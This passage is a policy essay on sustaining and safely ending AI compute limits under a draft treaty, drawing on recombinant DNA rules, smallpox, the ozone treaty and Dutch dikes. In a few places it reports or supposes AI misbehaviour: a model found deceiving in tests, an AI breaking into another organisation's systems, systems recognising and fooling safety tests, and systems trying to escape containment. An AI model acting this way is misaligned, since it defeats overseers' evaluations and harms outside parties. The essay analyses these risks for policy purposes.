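Another possibility, raised by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is that researchers found methods that suit large training runs because companies kept making their runs larger. A limit on training runs would give researchers a strong reason to look for methods that suit small ones, and there may be many that nobody has looked for yet.

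### Why the research ban matters so much

In the table, a limit can fail within two years or last for twenty, depending on the speed of progress. The research ban is the part of MIRI's draft treaty meant to control that speed, so much of the treaty's long-term value depends on it.

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for the ban. First, steady progress would eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Second, progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the required compute about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of normal progress, and another such jump might come with little warning. Third, a completely different approach to AI might need far less compute than current methods.

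The ban would cover methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, more efficient AI chips, and ways of spreading one training run across many small clusters. Narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Inspectors would check that approved training runs used only methods on an official list, and governments would interview researchers. The proposal describes this as feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

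A ban on sharing new AI methods would be difficult to enforce, since a researcher can carry a method across a border in their head. An imperfect ban would still have some value. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) accepts that companies can slow the spread of better methods by keeping them secret, but argues that small developers will still catch up in the long run unless shared progress stops entirely.

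*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make the world forget a published method. Even a temporary repeal would therefore have lasting effects. If governments lifted the research ban for two years and methods improved tenfold a year, they would later need a limit 100 times lower to get the same protection.

AI systems may also take over much of the research, in which case interviewing human researchers would achieve little. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that AI yet contributes enough to keep progress accelerating without more chips or people. By their rough calculation, each extra point on an index of AI capability would have to raise research productivity by 15%, and the recent figure was at most about 9%, though it is probably rising. In Tadepalli's simulations, progress accelerates in this way under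 49% of the combinations of assumptions. If existing models became good enough at AI research, governments would have to monitor how people used AI as well as how they trained it.

### Tightening a limit that people already dislike

A training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP mostly affects companies that can afford very large training runs. A well-funded university laboratory has about 16 H100s, so lowering the chip limit would affect universities, then small firms, and perhaps eventually people with good graphics cards at home. Each reduction would create new opponents, many of them doing harmless work.

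Controls on AI get harder to maintain as chips get cheaper. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the compute that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. After ten more years at that rate, a cluster as powerful as 16 H100s would cost less than $10,000. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that governments must either monitor a large amount of compute from the start or expand their monitoring over time.

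Under MIRI's draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the American and Chinese governments approved it. A government that had lost interest could therefore let the limits go out of date without leaving the treaty or breaking its rules. At the 2040 hearing, the head of the AI agency might have to ask a legislator for stricter limits when that legislator doubted the old ones had ever prevented anything.

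The benefits people give up would also grow. If unrestricted AI would have raised economic growth by half a percentage point a year (an invented figure), the limits would cost 0.5% of national income after one year, and about 5% after ten and 10% after twenty. MIRI's draft reduces this cost by leaving existing models in use and allowing exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. But if the exceptions are too narrow, opponents of the limits will have a stronger argument every year.

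Barnett adds that people may come to depend on AI at work and in their private lives, and that companies are building data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. Both the dependence and the investment would make governments more reluctant to restrain AI. This is a reason to adopt limits early, before people come to rely on what the limits would restrict.

### Catching up all at once

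If governments lifted the limits suddenly, AI could advance much faster than in ordinary development. Chip factories might have kept running while the limits were in force, since people need chips to run existing models. Suppose that at repeal companies have enough chips for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the old limit, and that methods have improved tenfold in the meantime. The first unrestricted run could then use 10,000 times as much effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods). *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective compute normally grows about tenfold a year, so this single run would represent about four years of progress, with no intermediate models for safety researchers to study.

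The jump could be even larger if the new methods work best at scale. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues describe a model in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If methods have improved while the limit held compute down, A is larger than T, and C equals T². A thousandfold increase in compute then raises C a millionfold, provided that A is still at least as large as T. Real AI systems may behave quite differently, but in this model a long period with little visible progress can end very abruptly.

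Governments could avoid much of the jump by raising the limit in stages, perhaps tenfold a year, and testing the new models before each increase. They could also restrict the chip supply beforehand. But inspections have to keep working until the last stage. If a legislature repeals the arrangement in one budget vote, or the treaty collapses during a dispute over Taiwan, companies can make the whole jump at once.

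### A failure that governments can't undo

A company may need 10,000 or more chips to train a leading model, but Barnett points out that anyone with a few chips could then run it. The largest freely available models are only about one terabyte, and developers normally make many copies during training. A government that deleted a dangerous model would struggle to prove to its rivals that no copies remained. Barnett therefore thinks that developing or releasing such a model would be almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments could recover from company lobbying or a refusal to allow inspections.

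The chance of someone secretly training a catastrophic model would probably rise as the required compute fell. Suppose that chance is 0.1% in the first year and grows by a quarter each year. The total risk is then about 3% over the first ten years and about 30% over the first twenty.

### What could make the limits easier to keep

Cheaper training might also keep people aware of the danger. If more people can afford to train a dangerous system, more will probably try, and inspectors should catch some of them. MIRI lists near misses among the events that might persuade governments to adopt a treaty, and a few well-publicised arrests could similarly help keep one in force. This depends on people treating the failed attempts as warnings, which they often don't do with near misses, and on inspectors catching the most dangerous projects in time.

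AI may make inspections cheaper. Anthropic's use of Claude to review suspicious transcripts is an early example. Scher and colleagues also hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips will reduce the need for inspectors. Whether these savings are enough depends on how fast methods improve. If the number of clusters that need inspection grows as fast as the required compute falls, the cost of inspecting each one has to fall by about 60% a year at the nine-month rate, or 21% at the three-year rate, to keep the budget level.

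Safety research could eventually remove the need for the limits. Some companies hope that AI will do most of this research, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work but consider it too risky, because early systems may not be able to solve the problem and more capable ones may not be safe to use. They may be too pessimistic, since AI could save researchers several years without solving the whole problem. But under a strict limit, researchers could test their ideas only on weaker systems, so it would be hard to know when they had succeeded.

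### The treaty as a temporary bridge

A treaty on training compute is therefore more plausible as a temporary measure than as a permanent one, and many of its supporters see it that way. MIRI writes that the agreement would give the world "breathing room" to make infrastructure more resilient and work out how to build superhuman AI safely.

A compute limit helps prevent a dangerous system only while it stays well below the compute that system would need. If such a system initially needs 10²⁷ FLOP, a limit of 10²⁴ leaves a thousandfold margin. That margin lasts about 30 years if the requirement halves every three years, seven and a half years if it halves every nine months, and three years at Epoch AI's rate. The halt of several decades that MIRI's drafters want is therefore realistic only if the research ban works well or governments keep lowering the limit.

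Governments also need a plan for ending the treaty safely. Without one, Scher and colleagues warn, leaders may have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building it themselves. Secret projects become cheaper over time, so leaders would probably be increasingly tempted to go first.

If the limits end on a fixed date, companies and governments could stockpile chips for that day, which would make the jump larger. The two governments could instead agree to end the limits only when there was good evidence of safety, but they might never agree that the evidence was good enough, and the limits could outlast the danger. A reasonable compromise is to settle the stages in advance, including the tests that models must pass before each increase in the limit, and leave the dates open. The governments should do this when they sign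 the treaty, because a government that already wants to leave is unlikely to accept a gradual exit.

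## When lifting controls is right, and when controls outlast their purpose

Governments can also keep AI controls for too long. Suppose the controls delay by five years a cancer drug that would save 200,000 people a year. The delay would cause a million preventable deaths, but nobody could name the patients who died because of it, just as nobody can name the people the controls protected. The legislator at the 2040 hearing may be the only person there who speaks for those patients.

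The agency has little reason to look for this harm, since finding it would threaten the agency's budget. So it matters whether governments have managed to lift controls for good reasons. The best-documented example is probably the relaxation of the rules on recombinant DNA.

### A pause with conditions for ending it

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into bacteria or other viruses. Berg and his colleagues feared that the new combinations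 might spread among people and perhaps cause cancer.

They described the risk as potential, not demonstrated, and said the pause should last until the hazards had been better evaluated or there were adequate methods to stop the molecules from spreading. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to oversee experiments on the hazards. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists universally observed the pause.

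In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and ended the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports overwhelming agreement that work should resume with safeguards, with only four or five votes against the final statement. The scientists now had a plan for containing the hazard, though they still had very few measurements of it.

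The NIH turned this plan into guidelines in June 1976. They assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks, protective clothing and showers (P4). Some experiments also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines were binding only on researchers with NIH funding, but Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, notes that other federal agencies adopted them and most companies complied voluntarily.

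### How the rules were relaxed

Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH in 1975, thought the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he explains that the molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection. Those experts knew that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to become an epidemic germ. But the NIH had not included a procedure for changing the guidelines, and opponents of the research fought over the process, so the rules hardly changed for two and a half years.

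| Date | Change | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| February 1975 | Safeguards replaced the pause | A containment plan, with few measurements of the hazard |
| December 1978 | Many experiments exempt, less containment for others | Expert reviews of K-12 (June 1977) and viral DNA (January 1978) |
| January 1980 | Less containment for some K-12 work, and often only a local committee to notify | American experiments on mice, published in 1979 |
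| November 1980 | Containment requirements lowered again | European experiments, reported in February 1980 |
| July 1981 | Work with K-12 and a few similar hosts exempt | A letter from representatives of local safety committees |

The exemption for K-12 was a large step because about 80% of recombinant DNA studies used that strain. In April 1981 the NIH's advisory committee considered going further. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The committee eventually voted 17 to 3 for a revision that kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and still required prior review of certain experiments.

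The delay before 1978 was also costly. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how European governments built a high-containment laboratory in Heidelberg, partly so that their scientists could do the riskiest experiments safely. The laboratory was soon obsolete because the rules no longer required so much containment.

### Experiments or just a lack of accidents?

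The 1978 revision relied mostly on knowledge of bacteria and viruses that suggested the danger was small even without special containment. K-12 does not normally colonise the gut, and infection experts agreed that adding a piece of foreign DNA would not make it dangerous. Where researchers had checked, the altered bacteria also competed poorly with ordinary ones. At the January 1978 workshop, virologists concluded that copying a virus's DNA in bacteria was no riskier than handling the virus itself, and usually less risky.

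The most direct experiment came too late to inform this decision. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin planned to put DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, into bacteria and see whether mice became infected. In May 1977 opponents sued to block the study, although it could have proved them right. In March 1978 a court refused to stop it. The results, published in 1979, showed that mice did not catch the virus from eating the bacteria. In a European experiment, none of the combined molecules was as infectious as polyoma DNA alone.

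The lack of accidents mattered as well. Around 1978, some of the scientists who had called for the pause argued against new legislation, partly because more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm. Those studies were good evidence about the kinds of experiments they covered, but much weaker evidence about experiments that the guidelines had forbidden or had allowed only behind airlocks.

Some of the pressure to relax the rules had nothing to do with safety. In December 1977 John Tooze, who represented European molecular biologists, told an NIH hearing that European laboratories were already doing studies the American rules still barred. French and European advisers had approved one virus experiment at P3 containment, while the United States required the stricter P4. Tooze's organisation also wanted Europe to follow any American relaxation, so that European scientists wouldn't fall behind.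 Each side could use the other's rules as a reason to loosen its own. The scientific evidence for relaxing the rules was good in this case, but the same pressure would have existed without it.

According to Cassata and de Chadarevian, the 1978 guidelines also suggested moving the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions. This was reasonable after two expert reviews, but would have been reckless in 1974, when hardly anyone had studied the question.

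In a 1991 chapter, Fredrickson warned against judging Asilomar by the fact that the feared hazards never appeared. The same caution applies to the later relaxation of the rules, since a careless decision can turn out well. The relaxation seems to have been mostly careful, because the NIH moved in steps, had evidence about the organisms themselves, and kept stricter rules for the experiments that still worried people.

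### Smallpox and a danger that went away

Recombinant DNA was probably never as dangerous as people feared, but smallpox was very dangerous until it disappeared. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. Countries that were still vaccinating the public soon stopped.

A lack of smallpox cases was much better evidence that the danger had passed than a lack of AI disasters would be. The virus infected only humans and usually caused an obvious rash, so it could not survive for long without causing cases that health workers could find. Health workers searched for at least two years after the last known case in each affected region and offered rewards for reports. When they found nothing, they could conclude that there was no virus left for vaccination to hold back.

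The United States had stopped routine vaccination earlier, in 1972, while smallpox was still spreading abroad. The country had not had a case since 1949, but complications of the vaccine killed nine Americans in 1968 alone. Officials judged that this harm outweighed the small risk of an imported case, which they could contain by vaccinating the people around the patient. Legislators deciding about AI controls are more likely to have to weigh the harm of the controls against a small remaining danger, as these officials did, than to find that the danger has vanished.

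Even the eradication of smallpox left some risk. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, caught smallpox at the medical school where she worked, which had a smallpox laboratory, and died. The United States and Russia still hold samples of the virus, and someone could in principle rebuild it from its published genetic sequence. Several governments therefore keep vaccine stockpiles, which cost much less than vaccinating everyone and let them respond if the disease returns.

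### Matthew Barnett and the pause that never ends

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote with Scher) worried in 2023 that an AI pause might have no such ending. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would legally restrict advanced AI with no fixed end date and delay its spread by more than ten years. This range is his personal judgement.

He divided moratoria on technology into two groups. Some ended quickly, such as the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA and a 2014 American pause on funding certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Others became lasting bans, such as those on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit. He put the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests in the lasting group because the 1963 test ban treaty made much of it permanent.

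These pauses did not end cleanly. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, before the test ban treaty replaced it. The pause on virus research ended in 2017, but the US government ordered another in 2025. The recombinant DNA pause ended after seven months only because scientists accepted rules that lasted much longer. An AI pause could likewise turn into regulation that governments slowly relax.

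Germany is a better example of a temporary measure that became permanent. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government announced a three-month nuclear moratorium and shut down the oldest reactors. That summer parliament voted to phase out nuclear power by 2022, and the last three plants closed in April 2023. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated that the phase-out caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mainly from air pollution by coal plants that replaced some of the lost electricity. But Germany had already adopted a phase-out in 2002 and had postponed it only in 2010. The moratorium gave a large and long-established anti-nuclear movement a chance to reverse the postponement. A temporary AI pause would be less likely to become permanent without a movement like that.

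Barnett also thought an AI pause would be extended by default. If companies had to prove a system safe before the pause could end, they might fail for decades, because a system could hide its intentions even from close examination. Officials might also extend a long pause because they feared the sudden jump in capability that would follow its end.

Barnett thought a very long pause would require intrusive surveillance because computing keeps getting cheaper. Even if a ban made computer hardware eleven times as expensive, seven to ten years of normal progress would cancel the increase. Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers and restrict what researchers could publish. He concluded that keeping a pause in place for more than a few decades would probably take a global police state, and that the resulting distrust and corruption could outlast the pause.

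Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 debate in which Barnett took part, considers this fear of world dictatorship silly. Treaties usually fail because governments don't sign or enforce them, and voters who dislike AI would still object once a ban interfered with their laptops. This is a good reply to the worry about a police state, but it also implies that the pause would end whether or not AI was safe. The article admits that a control can last without a police state, and gives the example of California's housing rules, which have kept construction very low for decades.

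David Manheim, who supported a regulatory pause, was mostly persuaded that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. He was not persuaded that a policy would stay in place indefinitely once everyone agreed it was irrelevant. That seems right, but people may never agree that a policy is irrelevant. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, predicted that whether to lift it would become a culture war issue almost unconnected to safety research. This is easy to imagine, since vaccination has already become a culture war issue in the United States.

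A permanent ban on advanced AI could also be dangerous. *Pause For Thought* puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but it gives a more than 50% chance that without AI, humanity will be dead or in severe decline within a century, for example because of engineered diseases. Both figures are guesses. If they are anywhere near right, a short pause could be worthwhile, but a permanent one would be a mistake.

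### What governments keep after a crisis

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American governments gained new powers during the world wars and the Depression, and afterwards gave back some of them but never all. In his account, each crisis therefore left the government larger than it would otherwise have been.

Some powers have outlasted their original purpose. In 1933 President Roosevelt closed the banks under a law written in 1917 to restrict trade with wartime enemies. American employers still withhold income tax from wages under a system Congress introduced in 1943 to help pay for the Second World War.

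But governments also gave up a lot. US federal spending fell from more than 40% of national income in 1944 to about 12% in 1948. Most price controls and rationing ended within two years of the war, and Britain abolished its wartime identity cards in 1952. Many American states limited the powers of public health officials while COVID-19 was still killing people. Higgs's claim is hard to refute because some law or office nearly always survives a crisis. Proving that the crisis made government permanently larger is also hard, since voters might have wanted pensions and a large army anyway.

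The powers that lasted in these examples were useful to the government, while price controls were opposed by organised businesses. If AI controls followed the same pattern, a government might lift the limits on AI companies, which are rich and well organised, and keep the surveillance it had set up to enforce those limits. People would then have lost both protection from AI and some of their privacy. A legislature could reduce this risk by writing a single law in which the monitoring powers expire whenever the limits do.

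### If AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that drastic controls could do harm from the start. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, with people and organisations staying in control. They think the main dangers, including inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power, come from people who use AI for their own ends.

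Controls designed for superintelligence could make these dangers worse. If only a few licensed companies may build powerful AI, they gain market power, and a theft or failure at one of them affects everyone. Defenders against cyberattacks may also have less access to good tools. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They admit that some of the measures they favour, such as releasing models for anyone to use, could make a superintelligence harder to control. Each side's remedy may therefore increase the danger the other side fears. Both could still support some measures, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

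They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they regard belief in catastrophic misalignment as one of these. This is a serious objection to keeping controls for decades because of a forecast, but it is less convincing when the people who reject the forecast would impose the risk on everyone else.

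Much depends on whether dangerous behaviour would appear early, while the stakes are low. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra after finding deception in tests is the kind of correction Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But Anthropic took months to discover that Claude had broken into another organisation's systems, so developers can't count on noticing every early failure.

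Narayanan and Kapoor compare the risk of catastrophic misalignment to the risk of an asteroid strike. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further observations then ruled out the collision. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could similarly show whether the risk from misaligned AI is real, and they want governments to make reducing this uncertainty a main goal of policy. But unlike an asteroid, which stays the same while astronomers measure it, AI changes as developers build new systems, so a reassuring result may apply only to the systems that researchers tested.

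### Harmless reasons for spending less

Spending in a prevention cycle can fall for reasons other than complacency. Some early spending pays for things a government needs to buy only once. After a flood, it is cheaper to strengthen buildings while repairing them, and the budget can fall when the work is finished. Similarly, an AI agency might spend a lot on monitoring equipment in its first three years and much less afterwards without reducing protection.

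A disaster can reveal that a danger is greater than people thought. After a terrorist attack, for example, another may be more likely for a while because the same group is still active. If a long calm follows, it can be reasonable to lower the estimate of the danger, unless the controls explain the calm.

Finally, governments may reasonably respond to public fear. If extra protection after a disaster helps people feel safe and trust their government, it has some value even if it prevents little harm. That value falls as people calm down. But it is unclear whether such spending makes people less afraid or reminds them to worry. All three reasons probably explain some cuts, but they would not justify ending AI inspections while the systems were becoming more dangerous.

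### Three questions to ask before lifting a control

These cases suggest three questions that can help a legislature tell justified relaxation from complacency.

1. **Has the source of the danger changed, or turned out to be smaller than people thought?** Smallpox had stopped spreading. K-12 had not changed, but biologists had learned that it was much less dangerous than they had feared.
2. **Did someone measure this independently of the controls?** Searchers looked for smallpox patients directly. A fall in accidents while a control is in force doesn't show what would happen without it.
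3. **Can the government reverse the step if it is wrong?** A country with a stockpile of vaccine can start vaccinating again. Nobody can reliably recall an AI model once people have copied it.

The second question matters because direct tests can be far more informative than a period without incidents. Suppose a safety test would catch a dangerous AI system nine times in ten and wrongly flag a safe one once in ten. An observer who initially put the chance of danger at 50% should lower it to 10% after the system passes. In the earlier example, ten quiet years under effective controls left that chance at 50%. Passing a second, independent and equally accurate test would lower the observer's estimate from 10% to about 1%, but a system that could recognise tests might deceive both tests.

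The answer to the third question determines how much evidence a government needs on the other two. A government can let companies skip a yearly report even if the evidence is fairly weak, because it can demand the report again next year. It should want much stronger evidence before letting them release a more capable model to the public.

| Decision | Danger gone or smaller than feared? | Independent evidence? | Reversible? |
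|---|---|---|---|
| Ending smallpox vaccination by 1980 | Yes | Yes, from searches for patients | Mostly, with stockpiled vaccine |
| Relaxing recombinant DNA rules in 1978 | Yes | Mostly, from research on bacteria and viruses | The rules were, but an escaped organism might not be |
| Raising the US computer export limit in 2002 | No, though the limit was harder to enforce | Little, since officials had not studied foreign supply properly | The limit was, but not the sales |
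| Ending voting preclearance in 2013 | Disputed | Little, because the improvement came under preclearance | Only if Congress agrees on a new formula |
| Lifting AI limits after ten quiet years | Unknown | Only if researchers have tested the systems | Partly, since new models would remain |

A complete halt makes the second question especially hard to answer, because researchers can't test systems that nobody may build. If the legislature requires direct evidence about those systems before lifting any part of the halt, the halt becomes the indefinite pause that Barnett feared. Biologists avoided this problem by studying polyoma in mice under strict containment. AI researchers might do something similar with slightly more capable systems in a secure facility, but the risk would be larger because, unlike bacteria, the systems might try to escape.

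Governments may also lift a control because it does too much harm, even if the danger is unchanged. Japan had a reason to restart some nuclear plants if people were dying in cold homes, even if another tsunami was no less likely. The legislator at the 2040 hearing could make the same argument about delayed medicines. To make it honestly, the legislator would need to admit that the danger might still be there, estimate how many lives the medicines would save, and say how much additional risk of catastrophe is acceptable in return.

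## What has kept other preventive arrangements going

The sea has not caused a major flood in the Netherlands since 1953, but the Dutch still spend just over €11 billion a year, about 1% of national income, on flood defences, fresh water and preparing for climate change, according to DutchNews (2026). Few Dutch voters under 78 can remember that flood, which suggests that support for prevention does not always fade with the last witnesses. The ozone treaty and Finland's emergency stocks have also lasted for decades, for partly different reasons.

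### How the ozone treaty became cheap to keep

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once the standard chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In the early 1970s scientists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British researchers reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

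The members of the Montreal Protocol tightened its limits repeatedly, agreeing in 1990 to end CFC use altogether and in 1992 to do so sooner. The treaty made this easier than most treaties do. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) explains that adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which governments must ratify, but a stricter schedule for a chemical already on the list is an "adjustment" and takes effect automatically. A limit on training compute would also need regular tightening, but under MIRI's draft treaty an emergency reduction would not last without American and Chinese approval.

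Trade limits gave countries a reason to join. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members or, after a few years, sell to them, unless the non-member was meeting the same limits. The treaty also restricted trade in products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Suppose a country saves s dollars a year by continuing to use CFCs and would lose L dollars in profit if every export market closed to it. If a share m of those markets has joined the treaty, staying out pays only while

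s > mL.

If a country saves $2 million by staying out but could lose up to $10 million, it should join once members make up more than a fifth of its markets. Joining also raises members' share of the markets of every country still outside.

This threat was weaker against China and India, which had huge markets of their own. In 1990 the members set up the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of giving up the chemicals, and both countries joined within two years. Developing countries also had a grace period before their limits began.

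Industry changed its position as well. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, began to support international limits in 1986. In March 1988 its chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts, but three weeks later, after a new scientific review, the company promised to stop production. Historians disagree about how much science and profit each influenced these decisions, but a worldwide limit would create a market for more expensive replacements, which DuPont was well placed to sell.

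The treaty's record suggests that substitutes mattered a great deal. Governments quickly gave up chemicals that had good replacements but argued for years over those that didn't. Methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, came under the same treaty, with the same fund and similar trade rules. Rich countries were supposed to stop most uses by 2005, but American strawberry growers said the alternatives worked less well, and the United States obtained exemptions for more than a decade.

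The comparison with refrigerants is discouraging for AI. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food, and a different chemical could keep it cold. A company that trains the most capable AI wants the capability itself, which is also the source of the danger. Narrow systems, such as those for designing drugs, might provide some of the benefits of general-purpose AI, but probably not most of them.

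### A danger that scientists could measure

Ozone researchers can also describe the disaster they helped to prevent, which the head of the AI agency cannot do at the 2040 hearing. In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated a "world avoided", in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a paper from an advocacy group, credits the treaty with preventing hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer and cataracts in the United States alone.

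Such figures depend on the assumed growth in CFC production. Some countries had restricted CFCs in spray cans before the treaty, so production might have grown more slowly than 3% a year without it. But the chemistry is well understood, and researchers can check their models against the ozone hole that forms every year.

Scientists can separate the treaty's effect from the weather. The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of whether the treaty is working. In 2025 the hole was one of the smallest in decades, with a peak loss of ozone more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average, according to WMO (2026), the World Meteorological Organization. In 2026 unusual winds made it the seventh-largest in 48 years. Newman told NOAA (2026), the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the harmful chemicals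 had still been at their 2000 peak. That is about 10% to 20% more than its actual average of 9.6 million square miles.

The treaty also requires regular scientific reviews, so governments do not have to ask for a new one whenever someone doubts the danger. Hundreds of experts contributed to the latest review, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

Because CFCs stay in the air for decades, the ozone hole has kept coming back each spring even while the Montreal Protocol's controls were working. The hole reminded the public of the danger every year while doing limited harm, mostly over Antarctica. The protocol is therefore a poor test of whether support for controls can last through a long period without visible danger. A working limit on AI would provide no such reminder, and nobody yet has a model of AI catastrophe that researchers could check against yearly data.

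### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Independent measurement also exposed cheating. Members of the Montreal Protocol had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a chemical used to make foam, since 2006, and a worldwide ban on it took effect in 2010. In May 2018 researchers led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA showed that its concentration in the air was falling much more slowly than it would have if those reports were accurate. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 25% since 2012, which almost certainly meant somebody was making it again.

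Investigators from a campaign group then found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly to two provinces. The Chinese authorities stepped up inspections, and by 2019 worldwide emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

The system worked, but it was slow and incomplete. About six years passed between the start of the increase and its discovery. Nobody located the rest of the new emissions, partly because much of the world is too far from any monitoring station.

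Emissions from a secret factory drift across borders, where other countries can detect them without the host government's cooperation. An AI inspectorate would have no equivalent source of evidence. A secret training run uses chips and electricity, and satellites can spot a large new data centre, but they cannot show what runs inside it. These signs would become harder to detect as the compute needed for a dangerous system fell.

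### The ozone treaty in 2026

All 198 possible members have joined the Montreal Protocol, and they have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. In 2016 they extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) through the Kigali Amendment. HFCs replaced some of the older chemicals and do not harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the following year, and that almost all members met their first targets.

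The money is less secure. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, down from nearly $1 billion for the previous three years. Only $360 million of it is new, and the rest is left over from earlier contributions. During the talks, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that the treaty's technical panel had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. The agreed amount covers roughly 41% to 57% of that.

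The donors had a reasonable argument, although this may look like complacency. At the July meeting, Australia and the United States said that the previous round had provided far more than developing countries needed. The $335 million left unspent is some evidence for this, but countries can also leave money unspent because projects are late. Many delegates thought the new sum did not reflect real needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

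The decline in monitoring is more worrying. The network of ground stations that tracks the ozone layer is shrinking (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). At the November meeting the members agreed that the gaps mattered but could not settle how new stations would operate. EcoPortal mentions worries among possible host countries about legal liability and control over their data. The air also contains more HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, than countries' reported emissions can account for, and the members responded by encouraging one another to share data voluntarily.

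Some sources of damage remain outside the main controls. Factories are still allowed to use ozone-depleting chemicals as ingredients for other products, and the members postponed a decision on this in 2025. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that leaks from such factories, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

The members of the Montreal Protocol have used trade sanctions only once, in 2025, when they suspended trade in one group of chemicals with North Korea, an easy target. They did not do the same to China over CFC-11. An AI treaty whose most important members were the United States and China would from the beginning face the harder problem of sanctioning a powerful country.

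### A legal standard for Dutch dikes

On the night of 31 January 1953, a North Sea storm broke through dikes in the south-west of the Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. The Dutch had maintained dikes through local water boards since the Middle Ages. Johan van Veen, an engineer in the national water agency, had been warning since the late 1930s that many dikes were too low. Having water boards with their own taxes was therefore not enough to prevent the flood, though people often credit this arrangement for Dutch safety.

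After the flood, a government commission proposed that the dikes of central Holland, where most of the country's wealth was, should withstand a water level expected only once in 10,000 years. The mathematician David van Dantzig supported this standard by comparing the cost of higher dikes with the flood damage they were expected to prevent. In 1996, Parliament wrote standards for the whole country into law and required regular safety checks.

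Under the present rule, by 2050 nobody living behind a dike should have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood, according to the Delta Programme's *Delta Decision*. That chance is roughly the probability of a flood multiplied by the share of residents who would die in one. If 1% would die, for example, the dike may fail no more than once in 1,000 years on average. Standards are higher where a flood would kill many people at once or ruin the economy.

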